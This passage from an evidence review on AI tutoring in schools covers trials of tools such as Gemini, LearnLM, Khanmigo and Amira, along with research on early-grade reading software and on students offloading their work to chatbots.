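Stronger students gained more. The effect grew by about 0.195 SD for each SD by which a student started ahead. By that estimate, a student one SD above the average gained about 0.45 SD and a student one SD below it gained about 0.06 SD. Teachers in focus groups mentioned gaps in reading and digital skills, and the researchers suspect that these, along with motivation, hold weaker students back. Mindspark in Delhi, which set work at each child's level, helped weak and strong students about equally.

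Students in Sierra Leone used the tutor much more than those in Tennessee. About 69% reached the 12 hours that the researchers had asked for, and 97.4% of messages were on topic. Students were mainly looking for a direct answer in only 5% of conversations. Another AI model classified the chats, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the contrast with Tennessee is too large to come from that alone. Children in Sierra Leone didn't have to decide whether to open the tutor, because the teacher had planned the lesson around it.

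The trial can't separate the effect of Gemini from the effects of the devices, pair work and new lesson structure that came with it. A charity, EducAid, placed a monitor in each of the 12 schools to charge the devices and fix technical problems, which an ordinary school system would struggle to pay for. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so software may help more there than in Tennessee.

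The researchers limited Gemini to students aged 13 or over. Most American seventh graders are 12 for at least part of the year, so many of the children in this report's age range would have been too young to take part.

Google ran the research on its own product, Fab AI led the evaluation, and Google.org and the Gates Foundation funded the work. The study was preregistered and used an outside test, which makes it much better than most company research, and the paper openly reports the gap between strong and weak students. No independent team has repeated the study yet.

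### Smaller and weaker studies

#### LearnLM in England

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports another Google trial, involving 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five English secondary schools. When students got a question wrong on Eedi's math platform, some received a prewritten hint and others a text chat with a human tutor. The platform randomly decided whether the tutor would write the messages alone or check and edit every draft from LearnLM, a Google model tuned for teaching.

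The most useful result comes from the first question of the next topic, which students answered without help. They got it right 66.2% of the time after chatting with the supervised AI, 60.7% after working with a human tutor, and 56.2% after a hint. The 5.5-point gap between the AI and the human tutor had a margin of error running from −1.4 to 12.4, so the safest reading is that the supervised AI did about as well as a human tutor and better than a hint.

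Tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's drafts unchanged. When they stepped in, it was most often to slow or stop the questioning before the student lost patience. One tutor described students who had the right answer and just wanted to leave while LearnLM kept asking them to think more deeply.

The researchers found no harmful content and five factual errors among 3,617 drafts. But they checked only the 926 drafts that tutors had changed, so the count would miss any error that a tutor had approved. More importantly, tutors checked every message before a child received it. The trial therefore shows that a qualified teacher with a good drafting tool can tutor well by text, but not how LearnLM would do alone with a class. It also can't show the cumulative effect of months of AI tutoring, because students switched between AI and human sessions.

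#### Rori in Ghana

*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) tested Rori, a math tutor that students talk to through WhatsApp, with students in grades 3 to 8. Those who used it in two school sessions a week improved by 5.13 questions on a math test, compared with 2.12 for the others. Oreopoulos and Low put the effect at about 0.36 standard deviations.

Of the 637 students who took the first test, 160 missed the second, mostly because they attended school irregularly. Their absence could distort the comparison if one group lost more struggling students than the other. The main calculation also does not account for students sharing teachers, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The study is not among the 52 that Walker and colleagues accept as strong. It suggests that a cheap tutor on a phone can help where teaching is limited, but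 the size of the gain is doubtful.

#### ChatGPT with extra prompts in Germany

Walker and colleagues describe a peer-reviewed German trial by Fütterer and colleagues in which 241 students in grades 7 to 9 studied physics or English with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Some students used a standard version, and others used versions that added prompts about why the material was useful or how to study it. The added prompts did not significantly improve students' knowledge, effort or interest, and the study-strategy prompts made the material seem less relevant to them.

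Every student in the trial had AI, so it can't show whether a chatbot is better than a textbook or a teacher. It does suggest that adding encouraging prompts is not enough to make a chatbot a better tutor. With only 241 students in three groups, though, the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

#### Coursemojo in grade 6

Coursemojo is the only reading and writing product in this section. It asks students questions about what they are reading in class and gives feedback on their written answers. Two studies by Schechter and colleagues compared sixth graders who used it with similar students who had ordinary English lessons. In the first, of 2,045 students in 12 schools, the Coursemojo students scored about 8 points higher on Tennessee's state test. In the second, of 2,771 students in 13 schools, they scored 10.5 points higher on the Texas state test, but the two groups' MAP scores did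 not differ significantly.

Both studies are quasi-experiments, so hidden differences between the groups may explain part of the result. The gains are in each state's own scale points, which can't be compared directly with effects reported elsewhere in standard deviations. Because the Texas result was mixed, it is unclear whether students became better readers or only got better at tasks like those on the state test. Before buying, a school should ask who paid for the studies, since the tables in Walker and colleagues' review do not list this.

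#### Goblins in Arizona

The 0.11 SD gain in the Goblins study, which Barshay reported, is weaker evidence still, because the study compared regular users with similar students who used the tutor less or not at all. Jing Liu of the University of Maryland led the study, and the research nonprofit Accelerate commissioned it, rather than the company. Liu thinks students used Goblins because they could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher, in any of several languages. The tutor seemed to reach students learning English and students with disabilities, among others. This is a promising lead on how to get children to use a tutor. Accelerate hopes to fund a randomized trial, which could also show whether they learn more from it.

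### How far the set can be trusted

| Tutor and place | Students | Who ran the study | Comparison | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo, Tennessee | About 2,500, over two years | Independent researchers | Usual remedial sessions, mostly with other software | District's standardized test |
| NUMI, Tennessee | 6,997, for one lesson | The researchers who built it | Same software without AI | Four questions a week later |
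| Gemini, Sierra Leone | 1,763, for eight weeks | Google and Fab AI | Ordinary lessons | Outside firm's test |
| LearnLM, England | 165, for seven weeks | Google and Eedi | Human tutors and written hints | Next question on the platform |
| Rori, Ghana | 477 with both tests | Henkel and colleagues | Ordinary lessons | Math test, raw scores |
| GPT-4o chatbot, Germany | 241 | Fütterer and colleagues | Standard chatbot | Subject knowledge |
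| Coursemojo, two US studies | 4,816 | Schechter and colleagues | Ordinary English lessons | State tests and MAP |
| Goblins, Arizona | 6,000 | University of Maryland, for Accelerate | Students who used it less | Year-end standardized test |

No study in the table is strong in every column. Khanmigo's trial comes closest, but it can't isolate the effect of the AI. NUMI's trial can, but it used only a very short test after one lesson. None of the studies shows whether a year with an AI tutor beats a year with the same software without the AI.

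Gains were largest in Ghana and Sierra Leone, where the tutors were compared with ordinary lessons in poorly resourced schools, and smallest in Tennessee, where the comparison was with other software. Mindspark's results in Delhi followed the same pattern. The developer of the Sierra Leone tutor also ran its trial, and developers' own studies tend to report larger effects, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the setting.

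None of these studies found that a tutor lowered scores overall, but this is limited evidence that the tutors are safe for learning. Several of the studies were too small to detect a modest loss, and the Tennessee students used the AI too little for it to have much chance of doing harm. In the trial of GPT-4 with Turkish high schoolers, where scores did fall, students used the chatbot a great deal.

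Most of the listed trials are in math, and the two reading and writing studies are among the weakest in design. Schools have almost no evidence on tutors for history, science or writing in grades 6 to 8. The LearnLM trial paper makes a similar point. The model in that trial had questions with exact answers and a ready explanation of each mistake, which a history teacher can rarely supply.

### Would newer models do better?

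Companies have since replaced every model named in the trials. LearnLM ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but its researchers were recommending Gemini 2.5 Pro to other teams by the time the paper came out. The German chatbot used GPT-4o. In Sierra Leone, Google switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks, so the result is an average over two models. Khan Academy has also changed Khanmigo's model.

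There are good reasons to expect newer models to do better. In LearnLM, the most common fault that human tutors corrected was that the model didn't detect when a student had had enough, and a better model might. In the NUMI trial, the tutor helped students recover from mistakes more on days when the website ran smoothly, so faster replies could increase the benefit. They would also reduce the tutor's main drawback, the time it took from other exercises. If Liu is right about Goblins, voice may draw in children who would never type a question.

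A more capable model would not have fixed what went wrong in Tennessee, because students there rarely wrote to Khanmigo. A chat window that opened automatically did not get them to write more often. In England, tutors changed far more messages for pace and tone than for factual errors. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student who wants a good tutor, but that "most students don't use it that way."

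The comparison between Tennessee and Sierra Leone supports the same conclusion. Both trials used models that are now out of date, and students in Sierra Leone used theirs for hours because a teacher had built the lesson around it. Newer models will probably help most in products that already get students working with the tutor, and are likely to make little difference in a chat window that most children ignore.

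Eedi has run a second trial that includes a standardized assessment, and Eedi's *Launched* gave summer 2026 as the date for results. Google has registered a trial of Guided Learning in grades 8 and 9 in India, which the AEA RCT Registry lists as part of an evaluation at several sites. The trial was due to end in June 2026, so its results will also be for models that schools have already stopped using.

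## What is known about children in kindergarten to grade 5?

Researchers know very little about how LLM tutors affect children this young. Walker and colleagues accept 42 studies of student tools as strong. None of them covers only kindergarten to grade 5, and the youngest sample runs from grade 5 to college. The trial of Rori in Ghana included children as young as grade 3, but it was weak. *AI, Home Tutoring, and Primary School Students' Academic Performance* (2025) is the public registration of a trial of generative AI homework help in Shaanxi, China, which was due to end in July 2026.

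Schools are adopting AI tutors before better evidence is available. By November 2025, Amira, a tutor that listens to young children read aloud, had statewide contracts in ten US states (Schwartz, 2025, *AI Tutors Are Now Common in Early Reading Instruction*). New Mexico pays about $2.7 million a year for it (Jacobson, 2026, *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*).

### Two trials of a reading platform that few children used

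The most direct evidence comes from two small randomized trials of an AI reading platform, reported in *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026). One ran in five after-school programs, with 174 children in grades 1 to 5. The other ran during the school day in two schools, with 181 children in grades 1 to 3. More than 80% of the children were economically disadvantaged.

Every child in both trials had the platform. The researchers randomly assigned some children to use it alone and others to use it in a group of two to five with a human helper. The trials therefore test the effect of the helper and can't show whether children learn more with the AI than without it.

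Program staff helped the children after school, and middle schoolers who did well in English helped during the school day. The helpers led a 10-minute check-in, encouraged the children through 15 minutes on the platform, fixed technical problems and finished with a few minutes of reflection, but they did not teach reading. Children working alone were supposed to use the platform for the full 30 minutes, twice a week, so the researchers thought the helpers might reduce children's reading time on it.

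| | After school | During school |
|---|---|---|
| Children alone / with a helper | 90 / 84 | 145 / 36 |
| Children working alone who ever logged on | 61% | 53% |
| Minutes a week, working alone | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Extra minutes a week with a helper | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Stories read a week, working alone | 0.28 | 1.14 |
| Extra stories a week with a helper | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Effect of a helper on spring reading scores | −0.05 SD | −0.13 SD |

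Children working alone were meant to use the platform for an hour a week but averaged 2 to 5 minutes, counting those who never logged on. Children who did log on averaged about 4 minutes a week after school and 10 during school. They used the platform in only about four weeks of programs that lasted 14 to 31 weeks. In those weeks, they spent 13 minutes on it after school and 26 during school, so the main problem was the many weeks with no use.

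The helpers increased use from almost nothing, adding about 22 minutes per child over the whole program in the after-school trial and 98 minutes in the during-school trial. They did not make children more likely to log on at all. Reading scores were slightly lower with a helper in both trials, but the differences were well within the margin of error, which ran from a loss of 0.22 SD to a gain of 0.12 SD in the after-school trial and was wider in the during-school trial.

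Children working alone averaged 18 minutes a week on the software in one of the two schools and 3 minutes in the other. In the school with higher use, the 12 children with helpers averaged 27 minutes, close to the 30 minutes a week at which the company says children typically begin to benefit. Twelve children are too few to support any conclusion about reading scores, but their use shows that a school can get young children to use the software.

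Robinson told Chalkbeat, in *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, that the trials don't show whether AI tutoring works, because the children used the platform too little. The researchers don't know why. Some children may have found the platform dull, and some may have been given other work by their teachers, which could have been better for them.

The children who logged on were not typical. *The Role of Human Support in Student Engagement with AI Tutoring Platforms* (2026), a set of conference slides by Robinson's team on the same trials, compares users with non-users in the groups working alone. Children who used the platform after school had started the year 0.38 SD above average in reading, while those who never used it had started 0.35 SD below. During school, 35% of the children who never used it had a disability, compared with 11% of those who did. A company that compared users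 with non-users would therefore find a large reading gap that existed before anyone logged on.

### Does the platform write its own sentences?

Robinson and colleagues don't name the platform or say whether it generates its own language. The platform gives children stories to read and feedback on their reading, and a program can do both using only sentences that people wrote in advance. The two trials may therefore not have tested an LLM tutor as defined here.

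The reading software Amira blurs this line. In Anthropic's *Amira helps millions of students master reading with the Science of Reading*, a customer story from the maker of the LLM Claude, Amira's chief AI scientist says the company uses Claude to prepare comprehension questions, hints and replies. The company reviews these before children hear them. Each time a child speaks, the software selects from dozens of the prepared replies, and no public LLM runs during the session. Amira is therefore closer to computer-assisted learning than to Khanmigo, though it has far more prewritten replies than an author could produce by hand.

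Other companies are similarly cautious. Amplify, which sells a reading program for kindergarten to grade 5, uses speech recognition to score children's reading but says this feature doesn't use generative AI. Schwartz reports that listening tutors on the market usually assign texts from a fixed bank.

Beginning readers need decodable text, which is made mostly of letter patterns they have already learned. When researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used six off-the-shelf AI tools to write decodable text, the results were often too hard or sounded unnatural. First graders may be unable to read an awkward sentence that an eighth grader could skip.

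*The Using Generative AI for Reading R&D Center* (Institute of Education Sciences, 2024) describes a five-year, $10 million project to add generated stories and conversation to an existing reading platform, with the company that makes Amira as a partner. The project focuses on children learning English in grades 1 and 3 and includes randomized pilot studies. Until those results are available, most of the evidence on early reading tutors is about software that listens to children but doesn't compose what it says to them.

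### How a listening tutor works

The child reads a sentence aloud from the screen into a microphone, and speech-recognition software compares the sound with the words. If a word seems wrong, or the child stops, the program chooses a kind of help and gives it aloud. For "ship", it might say the sound that "sh" makes and ask the child to try again. Amira chooses from more than 60 kinds of help, according to *Reading with AI Research Project*, from Northern Ireland's Department of Education. The program uses the child's errors to pick the next text and reports them to the teacher.

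Amira grew out of the Reading Tutor, which Jack Mostow's Project LISTEN built at Carnegie Mellon University more than 20 years ago. *Independent versus Computer-Assisted Reading* (Mostow, Aist and colleagues, 2002) compared the Reading Tutor with silent reading for 178 children in grades 1 to 4. For 20 minutes a day over seven months, 90 read to the program in a computer lab and 88 read silently in their classrooms.

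The children who used the Reading Tutor gained much more than those who read silently. In its entry on *Amira*, Evidence for ESSA, a site that rates research on school programs, puts the effect at 0.64 SD on a standard reading test, which would take the median child to the 74th percentile. Federal reviewers gave the trial's design their top grade in a June 2026 review, What Works Clearinghouse's *Computer-Guided Oral Reading versus Independent Practice*. But the tutor's developers ran the trial, and silent reading is a weak comparison for children who read badly, because nobody notices their mistakes.

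Project LISTEN also compared its Reading Tutor with human tutors, which is a harder test. *Evaluation of an automated Reading Tutor that listens* describes a year-long study of 131 second and third graders. Certified teachers tutored 34 of them one to one every day, 58 took turns on a Reading Tutor in their classroom, and the rest had ordinary lessons. The human tutors used the same stories as the software.

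*A controlled evaluation of computer- versus human-assisted oral reading* (Mostow, Aist and colleagues, 2001), an earlier report on a study of the same design, covered 144 children. Tutoring by teachers beat the software only in "word attack", the skill of sounding out unfamiliar words, and both beat ordinary lessons in third graders' word comprehension. This was impressive for a program of that time. But with groups this small, the gap between teachers and software would have to be roughly 0.4 SD to be distinguishable from chance, before any adjustment for earlier scores. The study could therefore have missed a moderate advantage for teachers in other skills.

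#### Amira's results in schools today

Newer results are smaller, as we would expect from the record of other software. Evidence for ESSA describes a comparison of 15,424 kindergartners and first graders in a large Texas district in 2024–25. In kindergarten, children who used Amira scored 0.26 SD higher than similar children, and in grade 1 they scored 0.06 SD higher. The study matched children on earlier scores and background but did not randomly assign them, so more motivated classes could explain part of the gain.

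In Louisiana, outside researchers also found small gains for children whose schools offered Amira. In its summary, Amira Learning says that use was lower than expected and that a randomized trial would be a good next step. In Utah, at-risk children who used Amira did better than similar children who didn't. But Jacobson reports that only 249 of 8,036 at-risk first to third graders (about 3%) used it for the recommended time, compared with the 5% of students who were heavy users in the Khan Academy study.

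### Why results from older students may not carry over

The Tennessee and Sierra Leone trials tested students who could read a paragraph and type an answer. A typical first grader reads about 60 words a minute at the end of the year, so a 60-word explanation takes a minute to read, and many children will have forgotten the start by the time they finish. Typing is even slower, and a six-year-old who has to hunt for each letter will probably type "idk" or nothing.

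Young children are also unlikely to ask for help when they need it. Asking requires a child to notice being stuck, work out what is unclear and put it into words. Tennessee's middle schoolers seldom asked for help, though they were at least six years older than a kindergartner. The National Student Support Accelerator's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026) adds that even in a period set aside for an AI tutor, the child has to decide to engage with it.

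Younger children are worse at judging whether a speaker is reliable. Even preschoolers can learn to prefer someone who has been right before, but they have to recognize a mistake before it can make them trust the speaker less. A seven-year-old who is just starting multiplication probably won't notice if a tutor says 7 × 8 is 54, though a 13-year-old who knows it is 56 may catch the error.

#### How often software mishears a child

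Speaking spares children the typing, but it works only if the software recognizes their words correctly. Researchers measure this with the word error rate, the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number the person said. Most of the speech used to train recognizers comes from adults, whose voices are lower and whose pronunciation is steadier than children's.

In recordings from preschool classrooms, *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) reports an error rate of 18% for children aged 3 to 5 and 12% for adults. A separate set of recordings gave 15.0% for children and 14.7% for adults, so the gap is sometimes tiny. Other conditions are much worse:

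| Speakers | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch children | 9.4% to 43%, using OpenAI's Whisper without extra training | *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026) |
| Arabic-speaking children | 66%, using the best of several Whisper versions | *Arabic Little STT* (2025) |
| Children by grade | Errors fall as grade rises, and are very high for single-word answers | *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* (2025) |
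| Children assessed for autism | More errors when symptoms are more severe, at younger and older ages alike | *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) |

Speech recognizers' trouble with single words matters for a tutor, because a shy six-year-old often says only "five" or "yes." Reading aloud is easier to recognize than conversation because the software can be given the expected words in advance. Companies such as Amira also train their recognizers on children's voices and to filter out the child at the next desk, so the figures for general-purpose software overstate the problem for these products.

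Even a good recognizer can annoy a child with false corrections. Suppose a child reads 200 words and misreads 10. If the software wrongly rejects 5% of the 190 correct words, it will interrupt the child nine or ten times by mistake. Even if it also catches every real mistake, about half of its corrections will be wrong.

Besides recognizing the word a child says, a reading tutor has to work out why the child struggled with it. Wendy Graham, a teacher in New Mexico, told Jacobson that her daughter stumbled over "usually" while reading to Amira. The program had the girl repeat the word and spend time on its meaning, although she already knew what it meant and had only failed to decode it.

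### Reading a story with a chatbot

Many young children experience books through shared reading, in which an adult reads aloud and talks about the story. A talking program can join in without the child having to read or type. Schwartz describes two studies of Chinese kindergartners. Children who read books with an AI chatbot made gains in language development, vocabulary and syntax, but children who read with a parent had better listening comprehension than those who read with the AI.

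A chatbot may be a useful reading partner for a child who would otherwise have none, but a poor substitute for a parent who would have read the book anyway. A classroom falls between these cases, because a teacher reading to 25 children can't stop to hear what each of them thinks about the story. No one has yet compared a chatbot with a teacher reading to a whole class.

### The case for using tutors in the early grades

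The strongest argument for LLM tutors in these grades is that they could give children more reading practice. Learning to read takes a lot of reading aloud to someone who will notice mistakes, and one teacher can't listen to two dozen children at once. Project LISTEN's 0.64 SD gain came from supplying a listener for 20 minutes a day. Children now seem to get far less than that, and the gain in the large Texas study was 0.06 SD by grade 1. These are fair objections, but low use is a failing of current schools and products, and the better-run school in the Robinson trials suggests that some schools can fix it.

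Evidence is better for older math software than for LLM math tutors. NFER's *Evaluation of Whizz Education* reports a randomized trial of Maths-Whizz, an adaptive practice program, with 10,369 English pupils in Years 2 to 5, about ages 6 to 10. Pupils in the Maths-Whizz group made one extra month's progress on average, and those eligible for free school meals made two. An LLM tutor would have to beat this modest gain to justify replacing the simpler software.

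Supporters also hope LLM tutors will help children who speak another language at home. According to Boston University (2026), 79% of Massachusetts fourth graders learning English scored in the lowest category, "not meeting expectations", on the state's 2025 English test. *DePaul University Study Bilingual Literacy Growth* describes 34 Hispanic students who gained between 0.55 and 1.27 SD on several measures of reading fluency after one month with the Reading Tutor. The study was very small, and the software coached the students in English. An LLM could explain a hard word in Spanish or Arabic, which would be new, but the 66% error rate for Arabic-speaking children suggests it might not understand the child's reply.

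Children with disabilities could benefit from a tutor that repeats exercises as often as they need. Schwartz reports that Dysolve, a program that adapts exercises on the sounds within words for children with reading disabilities, raised reading scores in a randomized trial in elementary and middle school. Because Dysolve is not a conversational tutor, this result is better evidence for well-targeted practice than for chat. Children with disabilities were the least likely to use the platform in Robinson's trials, and speech recognition works less well for some of them.

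Software can more easily improve on existing teaching where teachers are scarce, as in a class of 70 with no books. The Gates Foundation's *Amira Learning* (2025) records a grant of about $2.8 million for work in US early grades and low-resource settings in sub-Saharan Africa. The grant's stated aim is to demonstrate how the technology can transform results, so independent research is still needed to test whether it does. Schools with too few teachers also need devices, electricity and an adult to keep order. In Sierra Leone, the stronger students gained most from Gemini, a pattern that a tutor for children who can't yet read would have to overcome.

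### The case against

Critics argue that learning basic skills takes effort, and that software makes the effort easy to avoid. A child learns to add 8 and 5 by working it out many times, until the answer comes without thinking. An LLM tutor that explains too readily could do that work for the child. This concern applies less to a tutor that listens to a child read aloud, because the child has to say the words. But if the program supplies any word after a pause, the child may learn to wait for it.

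The argument about talking with adults has better evidence. Reading with a parent produced better listening comprehension than reading with a chatbot, and human tutoring works especially well in the early grades. Graham gives a teacher's explanation: "Kids don't do their best for robots; kids do their best for people." The best reply is that a software tutor need not replace an adult and might free one to work with other children, as when ten children read to software while the teacher sits with the rest. Whether this helps depends on what the teacher would otherwise have done with the ten, and on whether they are actually reading.

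In an interview with Moon (*Q&A*), Chris Agnew, who runs Stanford's AI Hub for Education, advises schools to move more slowly with student use of AI than with teacher use. For students, he favors extra practice on a specific skill, with the results going to a caring adult who can step in. For seven-year-olds, a listening tutor used that way is easier to defend than a general chatbot.

Many parents worry about attention and screen time, and some school systems have kept AI away from their youngest children. Amira Learning replies that reading aloud to a program that responds is active, unlike watching a video. It also notes that Horvath, who has testified to the US Senate against much classroom technology, reports an average effect of 0.52 SD for intelligent tutoring systems. The distinction between active and passive use is reasonable. But 0.52 is a raw average, and effects are usually smaller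 in large independent trials.

None of the trials described here measured children's attention, so neither side can say much about it with confidence. Schools can at least control screen time. Amira's own research found little benefit in extending sessions beyond 25 to 30 minutes. In North Little Rock, Arkansas, schools that tried an AI reading program called LitLab asked children to spend 20 minutes reading to the software and 20 minutes reading a physical book. Agnew notes that voice interfaces could soon cut screen time while children spend much more time talking to machines, in which case screen time would be a poor guide to what they are missing.

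Finally, schools can offer human tutoring on ordinary budgets. *Early literacy tutoring and children's reading trajectories* (Jung, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-year randomized trial of early reading tutoring in a large urban district. The gains were smaller than intensive tutoring usually produces, but the schools achieved them with their normal staffing and timetables. An AI tutor would have to match those gains, or come close at a much lower price.

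Boston University is recruiting first to third graders for a trial that could help settle this. The trial, described in *Study of AI and Human Tutoring for Early Reading Development*, will randomly assign children to Amira, a human reading tutor or their usual activities, with three 30-minute sessions a week for ten weeks. The sessions are live video calls with a researcher, which should solve the problem of children not logging on. The trial can therefore show whether Amira works for children who use it, but a school would still have to get them to use it without a researcher watching.

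## Can an LLM tutor make children learn less?

Most children in the trials so far used their tutor too little for it to reduce their learning much. A child who uses one heavily risks letting the AI do the thinking.

In a typical word problem, a recipe for 4 people needs 6 eggs, and students must work out how many it needs for 10. A child working alone has to see that eggs and people increase in proportion, remember a method for solving it, find that each person needs one and a half eggs, and multiply by 10 to get 15. Remembering the method takes effort, and that effort makes the method easier to remember next time.

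Help that comes too early raises a child's homework score but lowers their next score without help. If a chatbot gives the answer "15" in two seconds, the child gets the homework right but has only practised copying. On Friday's quiz, the child has to recall a method they never learned. A teacher who sees only the homework will think the class is improving.

Students can delegate some work to a tool without learning less. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, contrast a student who uses a calculator for one multiplication but still plans the solution with a student who pastes in the whole problem and accepts whatever comes back. They call the second habit "cognitive surrender". But for a young child still learning to add, even the calculator is too much help, because the exercise is meant to teach arithmetic.

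### The Turkish trial

The best-known test of offloading is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). It compared three randomly assigned groups over four 90-minute math sessions in fall 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 at a large high school in Turkey.

In the sessions Dolan (2026) describes in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the teacher first gave an ordinary lesson. Students then practised on set problems, with an AI or with only their textbook and notes, and took an exam without any help on the same kinds of problem. Practice and exam both counted toward their grades.

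| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with textbook group | Exam score, compared with textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base, a plain chat window running GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor, the same model with guardrails | 127% higher | About the same |

The 17% loss is a share of the textbook group's average score, not 17 points out of 100. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) puts the loss at 0.19 standard deviations, which would move the median student down to the 42nd percentile. It puts the loss for GPT Tutor at 0.01 standard deviations, which is effectively zero.

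The chat logs are consistent with students offloading their work to the tutor. Most students with GPT Base asked for the answer and copied it, even though GPT-4 was right only 51% of the time. The harm could therefore come from skipped practice, wrong worked examples, or both, and the trial can't fully separate them. A current model would get far more of these problems right, so students would see fewer wrong examples, but copying would also be more rewarding.

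#### What the guardrails did

GPT Tutor looked the same to students, but teachers had helped write its hidden instructions. These included the correct solution to each problem, so the model didn't have to work it out, and directions to give hints without revealing the answer. According to the education site Edutopia, they also listed common student mistakes and how to respond to them. Students in this group asked for help with steps and tried the problems themselves.

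The guardrails made students do the work themselves, which is probably why the harm went away. Judging by the exam, students with hints learned about as much from practice as students with a textbook and notes. The hints made the practice problems much easier to finish, but finishing a problem with a hint is a different skill from finishing it alone. A school that judged GPT Tutor by its practice scores would have greatly overestimated how much it helped students learn.

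Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that they had tested only one tool with fairly simple instructions, and the team thinks more advanced tutors could raise scores. The exam also came at the end of the same session, so the trial didn't measure what students remembered a month later.

Students judged their own learning poorly. Those with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as everyone else, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* adds that even high achievers were too optimistic. Walker and colleagues describe a similar result in an English trial, in which 344 students aged 14 and 15 studied two passages by using a chatbot, taking notes, or doing both. Students preferred the chatbot and thought it helped more, but those who used it without taking notes learned the least. Surveys showing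 that children like a tutor are therefore not evidence that they learn from it.

### What happened when students had chatbots at home

Rismanchian and colleagues looked for the same effect in ordinary schoolwork rather than in a trial run by researchers, using 3.2 million student interactions with ALEKS, a math practice platform, from 2015 to 2025. ALEKS added no generative AI of its own in that time, so any effect had to come from chatbots that students used alongside it.

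One study compared the time students spent on word problems, which they can paste into ChatGPT and have answered in seconds, with the time they spent on graph problems, which require them to move points on the screen. If students were using chatbots, time on word problems should have fallen after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, while time on graph problems stayed the same. This happened for older students.

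| Students | Change in time on word problems, relative to graph problems | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1% | −9% to +7% |
| Middle school | −9% | −15% to −3% |
| High school | −31% | −37% to −25% |
| College | −27% | −34% to −19% |

FutureEd reports that the average time per word problem in the older groups fell from about four minutes to less than three. The researchers suspect that some students now take only seconds, which pulls the average down.

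The evidence on learning comes only from college students, who take a math placement test on the same platform. When a supervisor was present, students' odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems, which would lower a 60% chance to about 53%. When nobody was watching, the odds rose by 85%, which would raise a 60% chance to about 74%. It is hard to think of anything except AI that would make students worse at word problems under supervision and better at them when unsupervised.

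The size of the loss is much less certain than its direction, since the margin of error runs from 2% to 44%. The researchers never observed anyone using AI, and they measured practice times and placement test results in different students. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS and may see free chatbots as competitors. In K-8, the study shows a small drop in practice time in the middle grades but provides no evidence about what those children learned.

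*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) found larger losses in China. It followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months and compared how their results changed as they took up AI at different times. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they spent 30% less time on homework, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. The full loss on entrance exams took about two years to emerge, so a school that tried a chatbot for one term would miss most of it.

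The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* reports that lower-secondary students lost 24%, compared with 17% for older students. Students who used AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5%, while those who used it for five hours or more lost 30%.

These students chose when to start using AI. A teenager who is losing interest in school may both take up a chatbot and do worse in exams, and the comparison would then make the chatbot look responsible for the effect of lost interest. Heavy users may also have been losing interest fastest. Exam scores fell by a fifth, a drop so large that lost interest probably explains part of it, but better homework with worse exams is the pattern offloading would produce.

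### A loss among university students

The University of Maryland tested its own AI assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students. In fall 2025, researchers led by Jing Liu, who also ran the Goblins study, randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors to add the assistant to their courses (Barshay). *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports that access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 SD among sections of the same course, enough to move the median student to the 36th percentile. Grades seemed to fall more for first-generation students.

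The students here were adults, so the result is only a warning for schools, but it is a useful one because the loss seems to have come about differently from the Turkish one. Students with the assistant participated much less on the course website, by 0.90 SD, and the researchers suggest that the tutor displaced existing learning activities. A tutor can do that without ever giving away an answer. The comparison also included only 30 instructors, so a few strict graders could have shifted the result.

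AI doesn't always harm learning at universities. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a learning gain from tools that instructors designed for their own teaching.

### Students who learned more

Contractor and Reyes gave 211 US undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Only some could use ChatGPT. Everyone then took a test without help. Students who had access to ChatGPT scored 0.28 SD higher that day and 0.21 SD higher a week later, although chance alone would produce a gap as large as the later one about 7% of the time.

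Part of the first gain may come from cheating, because students with AI access were more likely to break the rules during the first test. Leaving out those who admitted it cuts the gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second test.

The researchers read the chat logs and found that 61% of AI users mainly had it explain things or otherwise worked with it, 9% had it do the work, and 27% did both. The students who had it do the work had lost their advantage in essay writing a week later. This fits the idea that AI helps students learn when it explains things but hurts their learning when it does the work for them. However, the 9% is only about seven people, and they chose how to use the AI.

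Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 SD. Harm is therefore not the usual result in such experiments, though publication bias has probably inflated the average.

#### Answers against hints

Many developers took the Turkish trial to mean that a tutor should hold back the answer. *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested that idea with 199 US college students, whose average age was about 32. The students worked through 13 tasks on designing teaching materials. After each attempt, one group got the correct answer with an explanation. The other got encouragement and hints first, and saw the answer only if they kept struggling.

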